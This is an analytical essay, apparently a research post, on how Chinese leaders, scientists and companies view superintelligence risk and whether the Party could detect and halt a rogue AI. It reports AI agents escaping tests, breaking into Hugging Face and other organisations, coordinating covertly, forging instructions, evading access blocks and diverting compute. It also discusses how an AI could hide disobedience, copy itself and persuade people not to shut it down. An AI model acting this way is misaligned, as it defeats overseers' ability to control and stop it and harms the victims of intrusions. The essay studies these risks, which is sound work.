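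A week after the speech, Qiushi's website published Zhong (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), which explains loss of control surprisingly well. OpenAI had just admitted that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong compares the models to a pupil who climbs out of the exam hall and searches the teacher's office for the answers. They had no malice, he writes, but a capable system with one goal and enough tools can combine hundreds of small steps into a path its designers never imagined, even if every instruction it receives is safe. Zhong calls loss of control a real risk but also presents sceptics' views. The article also serves as propaganda, since it blames the incident on America's market-led approach.

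On 16 November, an article in the journal Qiushi warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The post cautions that some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst", and that the article may express the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

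### The talks with Washington

Xi and Trump first dealt with AI as a serious joint problem in September 2026. After their summit, the White House announced an AI safety channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump's officials use the term for AI in general, so the agreement does not show that either government was discussing superintelligence in the specialist sense.

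Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the two sides had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action on its own. Trump spoke the next day of "joint guardrails". The published Chinese wording is too general to confirm Bessent's version, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

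In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and a promise to keep humans involved would extend that agreement. But a person who has seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is only formally involved, and neither government has said how it would check the other's weapons. Beijing was also friendly because it hoped to prevent further American restrictions on chips.

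Six days after the summit, the Chinese army's newspaper published Zhang Xicheng's *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (2026) ("Strive to be first on the track of intelligent warfare"). Zhang wrote that soldiers had to race for first place in military AI, because whoever fell half a step behind would find it very hard to catch up. He did not propose removing people from decisions. Most of his complaints were about adoption, such as units that command new equipment with old habits, and smart weapons that cannot share data and so become "technological ornaments". A newspaper commentary does not set policy, but its timing suggests that officers see no conflict between keeping humans in control and joining the race.

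### Does anyone propose slowing down?

None of the leaders' statements calls for slower AI development. Ding wanted brakes and Xi wants early warning, but neither has suggested that Chinese companies should build less powerful models or build them later. Zhong explicitly rejects "refusing to develop and use" AI and wants faster governance instead. According to jacquesthibs, the November article in Qiushi doesn't call for a slowdown either. Ten days after it appeared, People's Daily Online's *The intelligent economy* (2026) praised driverless mining trucks and robotic arms as a new source of growth.

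The exception is an interview in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, with Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In Peng and Zeng (2026), *为何全球关注超级人工智能（连线评论员）* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), Zeng said it would be better to slow down a little and get safety right than to rush and lead humanity into irreversible disaster. China Daily published an English version, Zeng and Peng (2026), *Superintelligence development*, under the words "Better slow than sorry". The People's Daily commentator who interviewed Zeng had just accused some developed countries of pressing the accelerator to the floor, and Zeng said that countries with advanced technology had a special duty to prevent a blind race. Readers could therefore take the advice as meant mostly for Americans, but it is still notable that the Party's own newspaper printed it.

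### The advisers and scientists

Zeng is the most outspoken of the Chinese scientists who worry about superintelligence. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. In July 2026 he told a forum in Beijing that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI (Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026)).

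Zeng's long-term solution conflicts with the Party's desire for an AI that always obeys. In the People's Daily interview, he doubted that training on human approval would work for a superintelligence. He would rather it developed its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism than relied on external rules. An AI with its own conscience might refuse to help arrest a peaceful dissident. Zeng did not draw this conclusion, and he could hardly have published it if he had.

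Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, probably has more prestige with the leadership. Xi sent him a public letter of praise in 2024. In June 2025 Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". At a meeting in London in April 2026, he and Western scientists signed a statement warning that, within a year, non-state groups with little technical skill might be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. The meeting was the fifth in a series that Yao helped to found in 2023, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

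Xue Lan and Fu Ying are closer to government. Xue, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, chairs a state committee of experts on AI governance. He told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that existing agreements on AI were too fragmented to be fully effective. Fu, a former vice foreign minister, argued at a meeting in Paris in February 2025 that open-source AI is safer because more people can find its faults. Her position suits Chinese companies, which lead in open models. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed that openness made problems easier to spot, but said criminals could use such models too.

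Yao, Xue and Zeng all help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the country set up in 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. A Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest describes it as a network of existing universities and state-backed institutes whose main function was to represent China in discussions abroad. At that point it had no power to stop a company from releasing a model. Its leaders do have access to officials, and some of the wording in the November Qiushi article resembles what Zeng and Yao had been saying for years. They may have influenced the article, although the events of the summer could have frightened the editors anyway.

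Superintelligence has also become an ordinary subject for Chinese academics. At the July conference, Fudan University issued *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"), a report by Yang Qingfeng, Chen and colleagues (2026). Its advisers came from several leading universities and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Few officials would have wanted to sponsor a report with that title three years earlier, when the government was still writing its first rules for chatbots.

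### Company leaders and sceptics

Some of China's AI companies have been more ambitious than its government. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. According to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that he was committed to building AGI. Moonshot also aims to build AGI.

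China's AI engineers increasingly talk about AI that improves itself. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads model development at Xiaomi, told an audience full of policymakers at a state-backed technology forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year and that there was already a workable path to it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to the LessWrong post, and Tencent's chief AI scientist considers the idea very plain. Companies have reason to impress investors, but engineers at several competing firms now describe similar work.

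According to the post, Chinese companies now seem to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. Wu is an exception, at least in public. If that impression is right, executives may expect something like a very good employee and plan for ordinary faults rather than for a system that could outwit them. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment. That would be a reasonable way to save money if the Americans solved alignment and published the solution, but neither is certain.

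Liu, the DeepSeek researcher who worried about the censors, is more afraid of who will control AI than of AI itself. He thinks a few companies might keep the best AI for themselves and leave everyone else with feeble versions. He wrote that Anthropic permanently controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He expects AI to program as well as he does within a year, but keeps working because other companies would build it anyway. Many Americans likewise argue against slowing down because Chinese companies would build it anyway. Liu's readers were overwhelmingly supportive, and many dismissed American warnings about AI as alarmism or hostility to China.

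Chinese sceptics come in several kinds. Yang and other Party theorists deny that AI could be a mind. An executive at the company MiniMax told ECNS that AI would become basic infrastructure, "like water, electricity or coal". The computer scientist Zhu Songchun, who left Los Angeles in 2020 to run a state-backed institute in Beijing, doubts that large language models lead to general intelligence. But he does not doubt AGI itself, and in 2023 he urged the government to pursue it as it had once pursued nuclear weapons and satellites. The leadership has so far declined to do so, at least openly.

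### What elite students thought in 2024

Future leaders may think differently from present ones. In April 2024 Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. Xi studied at Tsinghua, and the Party has long recruited heavily from both. The Jamestown Foundation published the results as *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*.

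| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | about 80% | 7.5% |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| Developers should pause large AI systems | 35% | 43% |
| Safe AI requires cooperation between China and the United States | 61% | 26% |

Among harms from AI, surveillance worried the students most, followed by misinformation, existential risk, inequality and political tension. Bias ranked lower, and the suffering of AI systems came last. But when the students compared possible causes of human extinction, they ranked misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. These answers are compatible, because someone can worry more about existential risk from AI than about bias and still think nuclear war is more likely to kill everyone. The rankings don't show how likely the students thought any of these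 disasters were.

The students' worry about surveillance is the most interesting result, but it is ambiguous because the question did not specify who would be watching. If they meant the Chinese state, their view is closer to that of the Party's critics than to that of its security officials, but they could have been thinking of Alibaba or the CIA. The wish for regulation is equally ambiguous. It could reflect trust in the government, fear of the companies or a habit of giving safe answers to questions about the state.

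With about a thousand respondents, the figures would have a margin of error of roughly three percentage points if the sample were random. The survey's age matters more. The students answered before DeepSeek became famous and more than two years before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, so a survey today might find much more concern about loss of control. Even in 2024, more than a third supported a pause, which no Chinese leader has publicly proposed. The few students who reach the Politburo will first go through decades of selection by the Party, and those who still support a pause by then may have learned not to mention it.

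## Would the Party be better or worse at keeping a superintelligence under control?

No Chinese leader has proposed a pause in AI development, but the Party might still be quicker than an American government to stop a particular system that frightened it. Even if it cares little about the rest of humanity, it has a strong reason to shut down any AI it cannot command. It can also order a company to halt without asking a court or a legislature. In June 2026 a writer on LessWrong argued that, if rogue AI is the main danger, the more someone believes the Party thinks only about power, the more they should trust it to stop a dangerous system. The writer had assumed that China must not win the AI race, but ended up ambivalent.

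The post builds on Victor Shih's interview. Shih told Patel he was "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek's headquarters could pull the plug on its AI. He inferred this from his assertion that every major Chinese internet company has a team with that power. He gave no source, but the assertion is plausible because these companies already have to censor their users, and in 2015 the Ministry of Public Security announced that it would put police offices inside large internet companies. Shih also predicted that the Party would designate people to stop AI in every agency and business that used it.

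When Patel asked what would make these people act, Shih gave the example of an AI that produced material about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement the Party outlawed in 1999, faster than censors could remove it. The trigger in this example is the AI's output. But an AI escaping its developers' control would have no reason to mention Falun Gong. It could copy itself to another server while giving orthodox answers that would not alarm a censor.

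To stop a dangerous system in time, somebody has to notice the danger and tell people with the authority to act. Those people must then order a halt, and the halt must work. The Party's interest in control helps mostly with ordering the halt.

### Would anyone notice the danger?

In 2026 the American companies that test their models most thoroughly missed serious misbehaviour for days or months. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. It also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says it took until 20 July to find that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic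 disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

Nothing comparable is on record in China. Baptista and Chen reviewed more than 200 documents for the Reuters report *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) and found no agent running on a Chinese model that had escaped to the wider internet by itself or evaded shutdown. But they found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which such agents deceived people, copied themselves or pushed against their limits. The most worrying case outside a deliberate experiment involved ROME, an agent under development by researchers with links to Alibaba. Without instructions, it connected an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and security systems caught it.

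Chinese engineers do notice some misbehaviour, and some publish it. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* (Colville, 2026) surveys the laboratories' technical papers, of which DeepSeek's was the frankest. DeepSeek's agents had tried to forge official system instructions, brought down internal systems, and reached the code-sharing site GitHub even though the company had blocked other routes to it. But less capable agents are easier to catch, and a researcher at Redwood Research, an American nonprofit, told Reuters that agents misbehave more competently as they become more capable. The Chinese record is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone there would catch an agent as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

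Chinese officials have become more alert to the problem, though they started late. A think tank close to the state ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon (Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*). When Anthropic gave a few organisations access to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skill, officials first dismissed it as American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access, but later began to worry that such systems could endanger China, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. By September 2026, a safety framework written under the internet regulator's guidance listed agents that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or exploit weaknesses in isolated test environments, though laboratories still have to look for these behaviours.

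### Safety work at the laboratories

The newest independent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI. Seven experts, including Zeng Yi, graded nine companies from A to F.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
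| OpenAI (US) | C | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | C | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Meta (US) | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | F | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | F | D- | D- | F |
| xAI (US) | F | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | F | F |

None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, a document listing the dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The experts thought most of Z.ai's and Alibaba's framework grades came from Chinese regulation, and they called leaving existential safety to the government "complete passivity".

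The grades partly measure openness. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's questionnaire, and a company that tested carefully but showed the results only to officials would score badly. Hidden testing is unlikely to explain the gap, though. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that American developers do substantially more voluntary testing. The index also covers evidence only up to 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The companies with the best grades were the ones whose agents then broke into other people's systems. Those companies also had the most capable agents, so the break-ins do not prove that their safety work was useless.

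Measurements of the models also favour the leading American companies. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, combines a model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards into a risk index. In *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the index stayed low for the GPT and Claude families, while for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax it spiked early and then declined. The highest score for loss of control had risen by 50% in a year. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Companies everywhere seem to find it easier to prevent misuse of a model than to keep it under control.

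The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab wrote a framework with Concordia AI in 2025 that sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines at which developers should suspend development or deployment. But the lab does not run DeepSeek or Alibaba, and companies can ignore the framework. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy. DeepSeek had also stayed out of the second round of China's own voluntary commitments.

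People familiar with the laboratories told Reuters that Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi were building teams to evaluate safety. ByteDance has set up a data and safety department at the same level as its main AI division, but most of the work described in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is finding, generating and cleaning training data. In China, "safety" also includes controlling political content, so a company can employ hundreds of safety staff who mainly keep a chatbot from insulting the leadership. Few of them would know how to check whether an agent was faking its test results. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals constrain what companies and scientists can do about safety.

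### Would bad news travel upward?

The Party's record with epidemics is the best-documented evidence on this question, and it is mostly bad. The first known cases of SARS appeared in Guangdong in November 2002. In late January a team of experts sent the provincial health bureau a top-secret report on the new disease, but for three days nobody senior enough to open it was available. On 3 April 2003 the health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, knew of 60 in one military hospital. He wrote to two Chinese-language broadcasters, which did not run the story, and then *Time* magazine published it. Within two weeks the leadership ordered honest reporting and dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the city's official count rose from 37 to 339.

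The government then built an online system so that hospitals could report infections directly to the national disease centre without going through local officials. But when doctors in Wuhan saw a new pneumonia in December 2019, local health officials kept control of the reporting, and Beijing learned of the outbreak partly from documents that leaked onto the internet. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned former classmates in a private chat group. Wuhan announced no new cases for much of early January, while provincial politicians held their annual meetings.

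The central government also delayed. On 14 January 2020, the head of the National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, according to documents obtained by the Associated Press. The public learned six days later that the virus was spreading between people. Three days after that, the government sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people.

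In both epidemics, the leaders acted drastically once they accepted the danger, but they learned of it late because people below them had reasons to hide it. With Covid, nearly four weeks passed between the first doctors' reports and the lockdown. That might be far too slow to contain an AI that was copying itself.

News of a problem might reach the authorities faster from an AI laboratory than from a hospital, because China has thousands of hospitals but only a handful of leading AI developers, and the regulator already deals with those developers directly. Rules from 2025 also require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, often within hours. But a laboratory manager who has just promised officials a breakthrough has much the same incentive to keep quiet as a health official in Wuhan, and a strange training result is easier to explain away than a ward full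 of patients.

An engineer in China who wanted to raise the alarm would have to do it privately, through superiors or officials. A private warning doesn't tip off foreign rivals, and officials can act on it without admitting publicly that anything went wrong. It works as long as the recipient wants to hear it. Public whistleblowing is useful mainly when the recipient does not, as when Jiang went to *Time*. The index found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai or Alibaba, and Chinese companies have not faced the public warnings from employees that American ones have.

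American companies are not especially open either. The index criticises Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging it. But an American engineer whose employer ignores a warning can take it to a journalist, a senator or a competitor, while a Chinese engineer who did the same might go to prison.

### Would a Chinese incident have become public?

The public would probably not learn of a similar attack involving a Chinese developer if the victim were also Chinese. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI published its own account. Chinese rules require a report to the authorities but not to the public, and Colville thinks this makes public disclosure by either the developer or the victim less reliable. Z.ai used to publish a list of software flaws found by its GLM-5.3 model, and said the flaws were already public. It later removed the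 list and said it would publish future findings through the state's databases.

Incidents are harder to hide when they leave traces that outsiders can see. In October 2026 a research group called Swarmchasers reported that agents running on infrastructure it linked to Tencent had tried 2,818 times to get information from Alibaba's map service. After the service blocked their ordinary requests, the agents tried other websites and access keys that people had left in public code. Most attempts failed, and the agents were only looking for information such as the locations of entrances to parks and zoos. Two days later Tencent acknowledged that agents it used to evaluate other companies' models had browsed in ways it did not intend. The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* describes this as apparently the first such admission by a major Chinese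 company. Tencent was fairly candid after outsiders reported the activity, but nobody knows whether it would have disclosed it otherwise.

The Ministry of State Security has been much keener to publicise American failures. In September it told the public that OpenAI agents had taken over a German programmers' website and posted more than 10,000 messages there, including tips on evading restrictions (Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026)).

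Beijing could in principle know about every incident in every Chinese laboratory while keeping them secret from the public. But publicizing incidents also helps people at other laboratories make their systems safer. Chinese regulators and companies learned about agents that break out of tests largely because American companies and their victims described what had happened. If China pulled ahead and kept its own accidents secret, other developers, including Chinese ones, would have fewer warnings to learn from.

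### Would leaders stop while behind a rival?

After the summer's incidents, the American companies paused some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around a block on internet access during training, and the company said it would pause all other tool-based training and use of its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The pauses seem to have been short, since AISI published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December.

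These companies were ahead of China when they paused, so they lost relatively little by waiting a few weeks. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers accused them of "moving the goalposts". The person who can shut down a model at an American company usually profits from keeping it running. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the wishes of its executives.

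The US government can order a halt too. According to the index, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release in June, citing national security. But American companies could challenge such an order in court, and Beijing's power is much broader. During the June 2025 university entrance exams, several of China's most popular chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs to prevent cheating. Competing American companies seem very unlikely to do that on the same day.

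It is unclear whether Beijing would halt its best laboratory while an American one was ahead. The LessWrong post gives two reasons to think it might. China has turned away Nvidia's H200 chips to help its own chip industry, although Washington had allowed their sale, and Chinese authorities have publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. Both suggest that the leadership will accept slower progress to protect something it values. But neither involved stopping a system because it was dangerous, and refusing American chips may be meant to help China win in the long run.

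Other evidence points the opposite way. Chinese researchers and state media responded to American calls for a slowdown by saying that a slowdown could preserve America's lead. The Party has also tended to loosen its control of AI companies when it felt China was behind. A leader who felt this way would probably want strong evidence before he stopped a leading project, and the officials around him would know it.

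Being behind has one advantage for safety. If Chinese models trail American ones by four to seven months, China can see how American systems fail before its own are capable of failing in the same way. In September Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they encountered such failures. The lag gives Beijing time to prepare, provided that people survive the next American failure and can study it.

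Even a leader willing to stop needs good advice on when to do it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* says that in both China and the United States, the people who best understand how to test advanced models often lack authority, and those with authority lack the capacity to test them. Xi can act faster than an American president, but that includes acting on bad decisions, and fewer people would tell him he was making a mistake.

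### Would the order work?

A chatbot is easy to switch off because it does nothing when nobody is using it, and it stops if engineers disconnect its servers. The exam shutdown and Shih's teams are therefore good evidence that the Party can make companies obey, but only weak evidence that it could stop a superintelligence.

A superintelligence might have copied itself elsewhere before anyone ordered it shut down. It might persuade the person at the switch to wait, or it might be running power grids and hospitals, so that turning it off would be a disaster. China's drive to put AI into nearly everything would make that last problem worse. Shutting down an open-weight model at headquarters would not affect other people's copies. The LessWrong writer concedes that nobody could stop a sufficiently capable rogue AI, and authority over companies would not change that.

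The Party's power to halt companies would therefore matter most earlier, while a system is dangerous but still weak enough to stop. Signs of danger are likely to be small and ambiguous then, such as a test result that looks too good or a connection that nobody remembers approving.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese developers have a 40% chance of noticing such a danger in time, a 50% chance that the news then reaches the top, a 90% chance that the leaders order a halt, and an 80% chance that the halt works. Multiplied together, these give about a 14% chance of stopping the system. If the American figures were 60%, 80%, 40% and 80%, the result would be about 15%, so the Party's greater readiness to halt would roughly cancel out its worse information. Raising that readiness from 90% to 100% would add less than two percentage points to China's chance, while raising the chance that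 bad news reaches the top from 50% to 80% would add almost nine.

The real figures are unknown, and anyone who thinks that American companies would never stop for long should lower the 40% for them considerably. The Party probably has a stronger motive for control than companies that compete for customers, although it wants an obedient AI and might keep running one that only appeared obedient. It also has more power to make companies halt, but it seems clearly worse at finding out what is going wrong, because its laboratories test less and its officials have often punished people who brought bad news. The Party would probably be better than Washington at stopping an AI that openly disobeyed, but worse at catching one that hid its disobedience, as a superintelligence that wanted to escape would have every reason to do.

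## If the Party controlled an obedient superintelligence, what kind of future would follow?

A superintelligence that obeyed the Party could make it cheap to feed, house and treat everyone in China, and also to watch them all. The most direct attempt to work out what would follow is OscarD's (2025) *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. OscarD expected that ordinary people would live fairly well but that humanity would lose most of what it could have achieved.

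### A comfortable future that wastes its potential

OscarD first argues that common complaints about Party rule would matter less in the long run. The Party censors and arrests people because it fears losing power, and with a superintelligence it might have little to fear. If tiny drones could disable anyone who turned violent, the police would have less reason to punish people for what they say. Planned economies have done badly partly because no planner could process enough information, but a superintelligence might plan well enough to avoid another Great Leap Forward.

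The Party might forcibly assimilate ethnic minorities or exclude them when it settled space and created digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers). Almost everyone in a huge future population would then be culturally Han Chinese, so persecution of minorities would affect a tiny share of all lives.

Better information might not be enough to make central planning work, because bad information was only part of what went wrong in the Great Leap Forward. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao privately to criticise the policy. Mao purged him, and the worst year of the famine followed. An obedient superintelligence would give a leader much better figures than Peng had, but it could not make him act on them. Still, a very productive economy could absorb a lot of bad policy before anyone went hungry.

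OscarD objects to a Party-led future mainly because it would stop short of something much better. Over the past few centuries, people have come to take more account of peasants, women, minorities and animals. He expects the best futures to depend on further changes of this kind, some of which would look strange today, and he thinks liberal societies are better at taking such ideas seriously. People are more likely to find moral truths through open debate, if such truths exist, and even if they don't, most people will probably prefer an outcome shaped by many different views.

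A future could be pleasant and still be a near-total loss compared with what was possible. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a Party-led civilisation supports a trillion lives worth 7 out of 10 each, while a wiser one supports a hundred trillion lives worth 9 each. Added up, the lives in the first are worth less than 1% of those in the second.

### What the verdict assumes

That sum relies on ethical premises that many people reject. OscarD takes a fairly utilitarian view, in which only welfare matters and a being's welfare matters equally whether it is alive now or in a million years. He values democracy, diversity and human rights only for their effects on welfare, and he acknowledges that a Party-led future would look considerably worse to anyone who values them for their own sake.

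China has about 12 million Uyghurs. In a population of a trillion, that number would be about one person in 80,000, so on OscarD's premises their disappearance as a people would matter very little. Someone who thinks the survival of a people matters in itself would draw the opposite conclusion. The state would have few minorities left to mistreat because it had already destroyed them as distinct peoples, and on this view that is a loss however happy their descendants are.

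How good this future would be also depends on whether liberty matters in itself. If it does, people who can never remove their rulers suffer a serious wrong even if they are healthy, rich and content.

Other premises make the future look better than OscarD thinks. Much of the value lost in the example above comes from lives that never begin. Someone who sees no duty to create happy people would care mainly about those who will exist anyway, and might consider the comfortable future fairly good. The focus on total welfare also makes the objection less specific to China, since any government that permanently shut down moral debate would lose nearly as much value.

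### Would a secure regime repress less?

OscarD tentatively expects somewhat more personal freedom than exists in China today, but he admits that entrenched authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed control. The best statistical evidence partly supports him. Ritter's *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression* (2014) used data on all states from 1990 to 2004 and found that leaders whose jobs were more secure were less likely to use repression, but that the violations were more severe when they did. No leader in the data was as secure as one who controlled an obedient superintelligence would be. If the pattern still held, most people would be left alone, and the few who resisted could expect terrible treatment.

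Communist rulers have relaxed repression before. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released most of the prisoners in the Gulag, and their party stayed in power for almost four more decades. But Gorbachev's much broader reforms ended with the collapse of the Soviet Union, and Xi has repeatedly told Party members to learn from that collapse. If controlling a superintelligence removed a leader's fear of a similar collapse, he might be less afraid of reform.

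China's recent record is less encouraging. Deng and colleagues describe tighter control of civil society, the media and the internet between 2012 and 2020 than under Jiang Zemin or Hu Jintao, even though Xi grew more powerful throughout that period. He may still have felt insecure, in which case this record would not contradict OscarD's argument.

Some of the Party's control has little to do with security. In September 2021, China's broadcasting regulator told television companies to stop promoting effeminate men, who posed little threat to the government. A regime that controls people because it has views on how they should live would have no reason to stop once its power was secure.

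Superintelligence would also remove some of the reasons dictators have for restraint. Xu lists several ways indiscriminate repression can hurt a dictator, including foreign sanctions, lost production, public backlash and splits in the elite. An obedient superintelligence would reduce all of these risks. But Xu also notes that even dictators whom protesters cannot topple want to prevent protests, because disorder damages the economy they live off. That motive would weaken if machines did most of the work.

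Repression also hides discontent from a ruler. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem, which gives a ruler a reason to let people speak. He would lose that reason if an AI could work out people's opinions from their behaviour.

The Party would probably imprison fewer people, because it would have other ways to stop them from organising. It seems much less likely to allow parties, unions or churches that it did not control. Citizens might be able to complain more freely, but as OscarD says, free speech that cannot change anything adds little to a flourishing life.

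### Would it share wealth once it no longer needed workers?

Rulers have usually needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given ordinary people some bargaining power. If machines did all the work, a state safe from revolt would share its wealth only if it wanted to.

One reader of OscarD's post argued that because the Party is still nominally communist, it might spread the benefits fairly equally if abundance became possible, though it might also keep them for itself. OscarD replied that the Party would probably care enough about its people to give them something, but worried that a state would neglect people who had become economically useless unless they had political power.

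Oil and gas states are the closest precedent for a government that doesn't need its people's labour, because they can live off income that requires few workers. Qatar gives its citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs. At the height of its oil boom, Equatorial Guinea had an income per person close to that of some European countries, yet most of its people were poor. Neither country is a democracy, so autocrats who don't need their people's labour may or may not look after them. Providing for China's 1.4 billion people would take far more wealth than providing for Qatar's few hundred thousand citizens, but a superintelligence might produce far more per person than gas does.

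China's own record is mixed. Hundreds of millions of people have escaped extreme poverty since 1978, mostly because growth gave them better-paid work. Growth could not help people this way in an economy without jobs. The Party has been much less generous to people who cannot work. The basic pension for rural residents is around 200 yuan a month (about $30), while retired urban employees typically receive more than 3,000. When Xi called for common prosperity in 2021, he also warned against "welfarism" that rewards laziness. That warning would make less sense if nobody needed to work, so his view might change.

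The LessWrong post *China won’t win the AI race but would it be much worse* emphasises court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. These rulings suggest that the leadership cares about the workers or fears what they might do. If fear is the reason, better surveillance would weaken the leadership's motive to protect them. Xu found that Chinese counties with better surveillance did spend less on public goods.

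Supporting the population would take a much smaller share of China's economy. The economy now produces about $14,000 per person a year. If superintelligence made it ten times as large, the state could give every citizen that amount each year for a tenth of its output. The Party would not have to be generous to make most people richer than they are now. But everyone would then depend on the state for an income, and officials could stop a critic's payments as easily as courts now bar debtors from flights.

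### Could moral views still change?

Moral reformers usually begin as an unpopular minority. In 1787 twelve men founded a committee in London to end the slave trade, which was legal and very profitable. They and their allies printed pamphlets, organised a sugar boycott and collected hundreds of thousands of signatures before Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

Reformers in China would find most of this dangerous. In 2015 police detained five feminists for more than a month for planning to hand out stickers against sexual harassment on public transport. A participant in another forum discussion, *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, asked whether anyone on a Chinese forum could safely suggest that the United States might be the better steward of AI. Many Americans say in public, without fear, that China might be the better steward.

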